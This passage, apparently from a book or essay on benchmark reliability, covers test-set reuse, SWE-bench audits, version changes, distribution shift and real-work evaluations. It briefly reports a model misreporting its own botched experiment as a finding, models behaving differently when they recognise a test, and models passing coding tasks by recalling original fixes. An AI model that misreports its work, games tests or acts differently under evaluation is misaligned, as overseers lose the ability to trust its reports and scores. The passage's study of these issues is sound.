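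Blum and Hardt ran their attack against this version of the Ladder and against the ordinary scoring of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. When the leaderboard used 4,000 questions, Kaggle's method gave a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. They also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the top ten hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting, so this result shows only that the Ladder does no harm when nobody is attacking it.

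One weakness of the Ladder is that a person can open many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of cases needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also frustrates honest developers, who cannot tell a slightly better variant from a much worse one.

### ImageNet after a decade of reuse

If ordinary development resembled the attack, the most popular benchmarks should have become worthless long ago. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that models must sort into 1,000 categories, was a good test of this because researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same 50,000 test images for almost ten years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website and a similar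 period as the originals, and paid workers to check them under nearly the same instructions.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The top model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the models barely changed. The model that had ranked first came third, and AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ranked 64th on both sets.

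The scores on the two sets lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

This line is strong evidence that reuse did not cause the drop. For every ten points that models gained on the old set, they gained about eleven on the new one. Later models had more opportunity to fit the old images, so if their progress had come from reuse, they would have gained fewer than ten. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that Recht and colleagues also rebuilt, a ten-point gain on the old set went with a gain of about seventeen on the new one.

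The drop seems to come from the choice of photographs. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same pool, using images that a larger share of the workers had recognised as belonging to their category. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on one set and 2.1 points above it on the other. All the images had correct labels, so small differences in selection moved scores by 14 points. The experiment cannot rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because that would leave the slope unchanged.

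### 120 competitions

Kaggle provides a cleaner test because it randomly divides each competition's test cases into two parts. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but their scores on the private part determine the winner. Because the split is random, if public scores are higher than private scores by more than chance would explain, reuse is the likely cause.

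Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries. They looked most closely at the 34 that scored entries by plain accuracy, and found little overfitting. Among the top tenth of entries, the gaps were larger than a simple chance model predicts, but public scores were typically inflated by less than one percentage point.

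The exceptions matter more to the team. One competition had only 90 public test cases. Another had about 4,000, but they were brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues set both aside as outliers because their test sets were effectively very small. The team's 100 cases in 25 families are much more like those two test sets than like those of the four most popular competitions, the smallest of which had 3,171 public cases. The reassuring average therefore does not show that the team can reuse its own set freely.

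The results are mild partly because the competing models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. When models agree this often, luck tends to produce smaller differences between their scores, as with the team's 90 easy cases.

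Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still be 95% confident that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. For typical models fixed in advance, the standard calculation gives about 257,000, and accounting for the similarity between models gives roughly four times as many. With only 100 cases, the team can't measure even one variant's accuracy that precisely.

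Similarity between models also seems to limit overfitting to the held-out set during automated search. When Mania and colleagues had a program search for good network designs on CIFAR-10, using earlier results to guide later choices, the designs it tried agreed on 97.5% of the images. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 94%.

Developers' habits may also help. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one in effect follow the Ladder without knowing it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* therefore holds that adaptive reuse widens the margin of error, sometimes by a lot, but does not always make a score useless.

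### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

These studies cover image classifiers and competition entries from before 2020, whose developers mostly worked under the same rules. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, lets visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could privately test several variants of a model there and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

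If those 27 variants had been equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would have been about two standard errors too high. A rival that tested only one model would not have had this advantage. The real variants surely differed in quality, so some of the benefit of testing 27 of them would have come from finding a better model.

Access to data was also unequal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of all arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. In its experiments, training on such data more than doubled a model's score on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same kind of conversation. This training fits a model to the arena's questions and its voters' preferences, which is a different advantage from picking a variant that scored well by chance.

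LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed parts of the analysis, saying that its policy on testing unreleased models was public and that a company which chooses to submit more models is not treating its rivals unfairly. This answers the charge of favouritism better than the statistical objection, since the best of 27 scores is inflated even if everyone may submit 27 models. A better answer would be to base the published rating only on votes cast after the company had chosen its variant. This would remove the effect of luck in the choice, but the rating would still reflect any skill at pleasing the arena's voters.

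### Why rankings outlast scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who worked on the Ladder, the reusable holdout, and the Kaggle and similarity studies, published a book on benchmarks in 2026. In Quanta Magazine's summary of his view, benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable" (*He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay introducing the book, he argues that a benchmark is useful for its ranking, because rankings, unlike scores, carry over to new data.

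Model rankings held on the rebuilt ImageNet, and they also held on ImageNot, a set of noisy web images designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A ranking depends only on the differences between models, so it stays the same when all their scores rise or fall by similar amounts, whether because of an easier set of photographs or years of shared tuning.

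Hardt does not expect language models to show the same stability. The ImageNet models were all trained on the same images, while language models are trained on different and often undisclosed collections of text. One model may have been trained on far more material resembling the test than another, which affects the gaps between models' scores as well as the overall level. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test, so that all are equally prepared. Outsiders can do this with openly available models, but seldom with the leading commercial ones.

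The other difficulty is that language models are often ranked on many tasks, and the way the results are combined can make the order unstable. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two weak models join. They come last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, while B's average is still 1.67, so B takes the lead even though A's and B's answers haven't changed.

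## What happens to a score when the case set changes version?

A score can also change because someone edits the test. Suppose an outside programmer audits the team's set and finds that ten of the 100 cases are broken. Some of them check for something that isn't in the instructions, such as a particular name for a new function. The team deletes the ten cases and calls the result version 2.0. Its system had failed six of the ten and passed four, so its score rises from 92 of 100 to 88 of 90, or 97.8%. The system's failure rate seems to have dropped from 8% to 2.2%, even though the system hasn't changed.

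Both scores are correct, because changing the cases changes the benchmark accuracy that the score estimates. If the maintainers remove a share b of the cases, and the system passed a fraction r of those,

new score = (old score − b × r)/(1 − b),

which here is (0.92 − 0.1 × 0.4)/0.9 = 0.978. The fraction r differs between systems, so a revision can also change their order. A rival that passed 94 of the original cases, including all ten broken ones, would fall to 84 of 90, or 93.3%, and lose its lead.

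Maintainers revise a case set because the answer key has mistakes, the tests mark correct work as wrong, cases have leaked, or the best systems pass nearly everything. Fixing mistakes tends to raise the scores of good systems. Removing leaked cases lowers the scores of systems that memorised them, and replacing easy cases with harder ones lowers almost every system's score.

### How SWE-bench became SWE-bench Verified

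SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from 2023, shows how much a revision can matter. Each task comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system gets the report or request and the code as it was before the project's programmers made their fix. The system's fix must pass the tests they wrote for theirs, as well as tests that check that the rest of the code still works. The system never sees these tests.

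The programmers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject other correct ones. One test required a warning whose exact wording the programmers had settled in a discussion the system could not read. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers on each. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three reported a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks. In August 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's makers released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

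GPT-4o's best score doubled, from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of this rise could have come from easier tasks, since the share that would take a programmer more than an hour fell from 22% to 9%. OpenAI therefore compared tasks of similar estimated length and found that success rates had still risen, most clearly on the shorter tasks. This supports its view that the original set contained many impossible tasks. But a clearly described fault is also easier to fix than a vaguely described one that takes equally long, and programmers receive plenty of vague reports. SWE-bench Verified therefore covers a narrower range of tasks than SWE-bench did.

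### Why OpenAI withdrew it

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 82 of the 138 had serious flaws. In 49 of them, the tests required unstated details of the solution, such as the name of a new function. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs.

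The audit could find tests that wrongly fail good work, but it was poorly suited to finding tests that wrongly pass bad work because it skipped the tasks that o3 solved reliably. This kind of audit can make scores too high, and it favours the model whose failures the auditors looked at.

OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, reproduced details of some original fixes. Gemini did this for one task given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes and might have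 given hints, so another model checked the worst cases for hints.

OpenAI published examples of this recall but didn't say how many tasks were affected, so outsiders cannot work out how many points it added to scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a leaked benchmark can inflate rivals' scores. But the evidence also counted against OpenAI's own model, and the flaws in the tests exist whatever its motives were.

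OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of those tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set), and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

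### The ceiling on an honest score

If a share b of the cases reject every correct answer, a system that follows its instructions can score at most 1 − b. On SWE-bench Verified, the 82 flawed tasks would put this ceiling at 83.6%. When OpenAI published the audit, the best system was failing about 95 tasks, so most of its failures may have been due to flawed tests rather than the system's own limits.

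A score above the ceiling is a sign that some passes did not come from correct repairs. If all ten of the team's broken cases reject correct repairs, the ceiling on version 1.0 was 90%, and the original score of 92% was above it. The score alone shows that at least two passes came from broken cases, and the case-by-case results show that four did. The team should read those four repairs to see how they passed.

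On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the ceiling would be 70%, but some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. The reviewing agents found this to be the main problem in 4.1% of the set, and the engineers in 9.4%. If only the other broken tasks are counted as impossible, the ceiling is 76.7% based on the agents' review and 75.3% based on the engineers'. Even if a system that scored 80.3% solved every other task, it must have passed at least 26 tasks whose tests supposedly reject correct work by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.

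It could have done so by remembering the original fixes or looking them up. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It might also have guessed unstated function names from the style of the surrounding code, which is a legitimate skill. The auditors may instead have judged too many tasks to be broken. A separate audit, described on LessWrong in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. That would put the highest possible score between 76% and 85%, so 80.3% could be below it.

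A score can be inflated even when it is below the ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 near-impossible tasks on SWE-bench Verified, worth 6.2 points, yet the best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which was below the ceiling. After removing impossible cases from the score, it makes sense to keep them in a separate file, because a system that passes many of them is probably using something other than its instructions.

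### Humanity's Last Exam and the Artificial Analysis index

One name can cover several sets of test cases. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, first had 3,000 questions. According to Scale AI, the makers then removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search and replaced some from a reserve, leaving 2,500. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made their own corrected version because of concern that faulty questions were distorting comparisons between models. The original makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions.

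Artificial Analysis warns that its scores on HLE and HLE-Diamond are not directly comparable. For HLE, it used only the 2,158 questions without images. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, including 272 with images, and the firm grades every model on all of them. A model that cannot accept images still gets the text of those 272 questions, but if it answered none of them correctly, it could score at most 72.8%. Its score could therefore fall sharply from one version to the next even if the questions without images had become easier.

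In version 5 of its general index, introduced in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two tests, upgraded three and removed three others. HLE-Diamond first appeared in this version. Claude Opus 5 had led version 4.1.1 in August with 63 points. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, led version 5 with 58. A reader who compared those scores would wrongly conclude that the newer model was worse.

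One of the upgrades shows why scores fell. The firm now uses only 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a physics reasoning test, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the remaining 40 scores 71% on the full set but 50% on the reduced one.

The new version also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from three points to 12. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, although the developer of the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet released them when Artificial Analysis made the comparison. Tests with secret cases or answers now make up 60% of the index, so the gap may have grown because leaked questions had raised the open models' old scores more than the leader's. But the new tests also involve different kinds of work, and we can't tell from the total scores which explanation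 is right.

Scores can change even when the questions stay the same. For version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of its tests and adopted corrected tasks and grading for a fourth. Most of the tested models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. A version number should therefore cover the grader as well as the cases.

Frequent revision makes progress harder to follow. Artificial Analysis (2026) says it held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, then issued version 4.2 in September because models were improving so quickly.

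### Linking one version to the next

The most direct way to compare results across versions is to run old systems on the new set. If a revision only deletes cases, the team can instead drop those cases from each system's old results. New or altered cases do need new runs. Epoch AI faced this issue with FrontierMath, its set of unpublished mathematics problems. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the finished audit corrected 42% of the problems, and that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch AI then published scores on the corrected version for a selection of notable earlier models.

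A tester can rerun the old system only if it still exists and the tester can recreate its configuration. Providers withdraw models and may change what they serve under the same name.

A second method is to keep some cases in both versions. Suppose an old system, now withdrawn, passed 75 of the 100 cases in version 1. Version 2 keeps 40 of those cases and adds 60 new ones, and a new system passes 80 of its 100. The total rises by five points, but on the 40 shared cases the old system passed 30 and the new one passes 36, a gain of 15 points, so the added cases are probably harder. This estimate is rough because there are only 40 shared cases. If the two systems' results differ on ten of them, and the new system passes eight of those ten, the standard error of the gain is 7.5 points and its 95% interval runs from about zero to 30.

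This method assumes that the shared cases represent the whole set, that the scoring and conditions have not changed, and that the shared cases have not leaked in the meantime. Leaks are a serious worry because the shared cases have been in use longest. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* that makers of educational tests routinely monitor reused questions for statistical shifts, which can reveal a leak. The team could do the same by checking whether newer systems improve much more on the shared cases than on fresh cases that were equally hard for older systems.

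The third method uses a statistical technique called item response theory to estimate every case's difficulty and every system's ability on one scale. Two systems can be placed on this scale without having attempted the same cases, as long as other systems or cases connect the two sets. The usual form assumes that a single ability explains the results and that a case that is hard for one system is hard for others of the same ability. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the estimates also depend on which models supplied the data.

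Experiments by Hu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a question is equally difficult for every system. They ranked six models by their results on a benchmark, ran each question 20 times per model, and flagged questions on which weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would readily explain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they flagged 4% of questions when all six models came from the Qwen2.5 family, but 28% when the models came from different families. On GPQA, a set of science questions, they flagged about half or more in every group of models. Some of the flagged questions may be faulty, but others may suit one kind of model better. A common difficulty scale built from one company's models could therefore mislead a tester who applies it to another's.

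When no link between versions is available, it is honest to report their scores separately. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka lists scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and enters "N/A" for a model with no score on the newer version.

### What to record with a result

All three methods depend on records from the original test. A result that others can compare later should include:

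- the name, version and size of the case set, and any subset that the tester used;
- the scorer, including the version and instructions of any AI model that graded answers;
- the full configuration, from the model snapshot and exact prompt to the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) and its limits;
- the date of the runs, and whether the system had internet access;
- the number of runs per case and the rule for combining them;
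- the result of every run on every case, with the system's full output.

The harness alone can change a score more than a new version of the case set does. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a better one.

Case-level results are the easiest to leave out and the hardest to recover. The team's system passed 92 of 100 cases, and version 2.0 dropped ten of them. From those totals alone, the new score could be anywhere from 91.1% to 100%, depending on how many of the eight failures were among the dropped cases. The case-level results show that it is 97.8%. If the maintainers fix a test instead of deleting it, the team can regrade its saved outputs without running the system again.

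Maintainers also have to say which cases they changed. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, observes that OpenAI published its findings about both SWE-bench sets without labelling the individual tasks. Other developers therefore cannot recalculate their scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. Maintainers of secret sets can do part of this without revealing anything about the cases' content, by giving each case a permanent number and publishing whether it was passed or failed under that number.

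## Does the result carry over to different cases and conditions?

A good record shows later readers exactly which cases the system attempted and under what conditions. But the team's programmers will give the system work that isn't in any version of the set, such as faults in long programs or badly described requests from colleagues. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases or conditions the team tested and those it wants to draw a conclusion about.

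A narrow confidence interval gives no protection against such a shift. Suppose the team tests a million short programs and finds a pass rate of 92%, accurate to a tenth of a point. If 30% of the faults at work are in long programs, and the system repairs a fraction p of those, its pass rate at work is

0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × p.

The system's overall repair rate is 64.4% if it repairs no long programs and 94.4% if it repairs them all. Testing another million short programs would not narrow this 30-point range. To narrow it, the team has to test long programs or have a good reason to think that length makes little difference. This is a practical example of Goodman's riddle about which patterns in observed cases can be extended to new ones.

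A change in the mix of cases is easier to handle if the test included every kind. In the earlier example of the fault log, the system repaired 96% of the short programs and 60% of the long ones. If long programs grow from a tenth of the log to half of it, the estimated overall pass rate falls from 92.4% to 78%, which the team can work out without running the system again. This calculation assumes that the pass rate for each kind stays the same.

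### Six kinds of change

Cases at work can differ from the team's test cases in several ways:

| What changes | In the test | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Full, careful instructions | "The sales report is wrong again" |
| Content | Faulty loops | Faulty database queries |
| Difficulty | One planted fault | Three faults that hide each other |
| Interface | Direct connection to the model | A chat window |
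| Length of task | A few minutes' work | Two days' work |
| Period | This year's software libraries | Next year's |

Several of these usually change together. If the system passed 92% of the test cases but only 70% of the programmers' requests, the team would not know whether to write better instructions or to stop sending it long programs. Experiments that change one thing at a time can separate the causes.

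### GSM-Symbolic and its successors

The best-known experiment of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. As *GSM-SEM* (2026) explains, the templates vary names and numbers, so testers can score a model on many versions of the same problem. Scores tended to fall when the numbers changed, and they fell further when the researchers added steps to the problem. Adding a remark that had no bearing on the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. For example, one problem asked how many kiwis someone had picked over three days and mentioned that five were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five.

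*GSM-Symbolic* also stressed how much scores varied between versions of the same 100 questions, but luck could explain much of this variation. If a model has an 85% chance of answering each question correctly, its best score on 50 sets of 100 questions will typically be about 16 points above its worst. Changing the numbers in a question can also make the arithmetic harder. The effect of the irrelevant remark is better evidence of a weakness, because the remark didn't change the correct calculation.

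That weakness seems to have shrunk in stronger models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the same 100 problems. Earlier studies had mostly applied one kind of change at one strength, but this one applied seven kinds at increasing strengths, which shows how quickly each model gets worse. Only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when given irrelevant context. The stronger models handled most of the changes to format and wording.

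Harder changes of form still cause failures. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of AIME competition problems in 13 ways. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, so one model's robustness is a poor guide to another's. All the models handled substituted words fairly well, but accuracy dropped to zero for some open-weight models when the changes distorted the syntax or encoded the text visually. A model may have to decode such text before it can start on the mathematics, so these failures could reflect trouble reading the problems rather than reasoning about them.

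### When the average hides the changes

Suppose the team puts an unrelated log file in front of every instruction and the score stays at 92. Perhaps no result changed, or perhaps six cases went from pass to fail while six others went from fail to pass. The second possibility would worry a programmer whose work resembled the six that now fail.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for such changes by putting about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. They ran each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different passages. If δᵢ is the change in the pass rate on question i, and there are N questions, then

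net change = (1/N) Σ δᵢ

average movement = (1/N) Σ |δᵢ|.

If one question improves by 20 points and another worsens by 20, the net change is zero and the average movement is 20 points.

The researchers tested eight models on four benchmarks, which gives 32 comparisons. Reynolds reports that the median size of the net change was 0.7 points, while the median average movement was 6.8.

Part of the 6.8 points is due to chance. If a model passes a question half the time, its observed pass rate will typically differ by about 13 points between two batches of 20 runs, even if nothing has changed. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by resampling the runs that had no extra text, then subtracted it. After this correction, the median movement across the 32 comparisons is about 4.0 points, which is still almost six times the median net change.

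The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most accounted for 88% of the movement in scores. Mistral Large 3 lost only 1.8 points overall on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but 51.6 points on the worst-affected tenth, after the correction for noise.

The affected questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the average correlation between two models' changes was zero, so a list of one model's fragile questions would not help predict another's. All the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. More reasoning reduced the instability but did not remove it, so systems that reason at length may be steadier than these figures suggest.

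A system can also be unsafe even if its results change little. As Reynolds points out, a case that fails badly before and after the change adds nothing to either measure. If the team's eight failures stay failures when it adds the log file, the system will look perfectly stable. The team therefore needs the results for each case under both conditions, as well as the differences between them.

### From the API to the chat window

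Most benchmark scores come from tests run through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly to a model. Most people instead use a chat window, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters and tools.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested whether scores carry over from APIs to chatbots. Between March and May 2026, they ran seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families on nine benchmarks, with five runs per question. They sent identical prompts to both interfaces within seconds of each other, used a fresh browser session for every run, and turned off memory and chat history. They also turned off web search where they could, and told Gemini not to use it.

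Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat window, with a standard error of 1.1. All seven systems did worse in the chat window, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The largest single gap was 28 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story. Results were also less consistent in the chat window, where two runs of the same question gave the same result 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

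Systems' rankings through the API only partly matched their rankings in the chat window. The correlation between a benchmark's two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test on which scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%. The benchmarks could therefore identify large differences that held in both settings, but not small ones. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 points in the chat window.

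Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat results through the API. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions made the answers about as inconsistent as those in the chat window but hardly changed the accuracy gap. The average size of the gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points for the five systems they could test this way. Changing the sampling settings did not close the gap either.

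The researchers could not confirm that the companies served exactly the same model through both interfaces, so the interface may not have caused the whole gap. A buyer who uses the chat window gets the lower performance whatever the cause. The gap may be a different size on the full benchmarks, because 858 of the questions came from a shortened set that other researchers had chosen to be especially informative about models' abilities.

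Changing one thing at a time can also miss effects that appear only in combination. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant in four conditions: through the API and in ChatGPT, each with and without web search. It used 401 questions about social bias and safety from two benchmarks and ran each question three times per condition. Without search, ChatGPT was less accurate than the API on both benchmarks. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to eight points, and on one benchmark it made ChatGPT more accurate than the API. On that benchmark, a tester who compared the interfaces only with search off would have been wrong about which is more accurate with search on.

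A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models of the time could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a model takes more care when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how carefully it works the rest of the time.

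### Accuracy on the line

Research on image classifiers is more encouraging. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues tested many models on data like their training data and on shifted data, such as satellite images from later years. They plotted each model's accuracy on the familiar data against its accuracy on the shifted data. For many datasets, the points lay close to a straight line once they rescaled the axes, so models that did better on familiar data reliably did better on shifted data too.

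The rebuilt ImageNet test gave a similar result. Recht and colleagues fitted a line relating models' scores on the old photographs to their scores on the new ones. By that line, a model that scores 80% on the old photographs should score about 69% on the new ones. The drop is predictable, but only after someone has tested a range of models on the new data to find the line. A single system's score of 92% is not enough to find it.

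The pattern has exceptions. For models that detect tumours in tissue samples, accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals poorly predicted accuracy at a new hospital. The pattern also failed to hold for some artificial distortions of small photographs. Teney and colleagues (2022) later found real datasets on which some models with higher accuracy on familiar cases had lower accuracy on shifted ones.

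Hardt's warning that language models learn from different data applies here too, so they may not all lie on one line. The data company Mercor extended GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, with new tasks, and publishes scores on both:

| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 points |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 points |
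| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 points |

The model with the lowest score on the original tasks has the highest score on the new ones. Harder tasks could explain why every score fell, but not why some fell more than others. The public tasks may have influenced how some developers trained their models, or the new tasks may suit Fable 5 better. Five strong models are also a weak test of a trend, because a trend that holds across models ranging from poor to excellent can be hard to see among models with similar scores.

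### Benchmark standing and real work

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, which can hide how a model's performance varies by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The software engineering scores are more relevant to a team that wants programs repaired.

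For the work comparison, Epoch AI gave models tasks such as designing a graphic and planning a research project, then graded the results by the standard it sets for employees. The first round, in October, tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

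A system can meet 65% of the requirements without completing 65% of the tasks. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their token limits so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

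Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were tested in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on the Capabilities Index. A top score on the index was therefore not enough to show that a model could take over these tasks.

The comparison uses about a dozen tasks from one organisation, so a few results can move an average by several points. Epoch AI also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing it makes the average lower than it would be over all of Epoch AI's work, as happens with benchmarks that drop easy cases.

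Tests that use realistic work can give very different impressions of the same model. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of the projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. It scored 78.6% on the original GDPval. The two tests differ in content, length and scoring, so neither figure is a general rate of success at paid work.

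The 15.8% is fast progress, since the best system scored only 2.5% when the index first appeared. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are clearly defined and mostly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that a system could do a whole job, which also requires working out what the task is and finding the information it needs.

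### Testing the intended use

If a team knows what it will use a system for, it can test the system on samples of that work. Reynolds gives an invented example in which an employment-law group in Ontario wants an AI application to draft research memos. The underlying model scores high on a legal-reasoning benchmark, but the benchmark supplies the relevant texts with each question. The application has to find those texts in the firm's database, and a lawyer checks every line of the memo before it leaves the firm.

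The firm plans to use the application for requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and requests about how much notice an employer must give. It develops the application on old client files, then tests it on later files not used in development. The test has 200 requests of each kind, each from a different file. Before the application writes anything, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. A memo is defective if it omits one of these, cites something that cannot be found, or cites a passage that does not support the point.

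To test one likely weakness, the firm inserts similar but legally irrelevant cases near the top of the search results and has the application draft a second memo for each request. The inserted cases don't change the correct answer. Different lawyers review the two drafts, so nobody checks the second after learning from the first.

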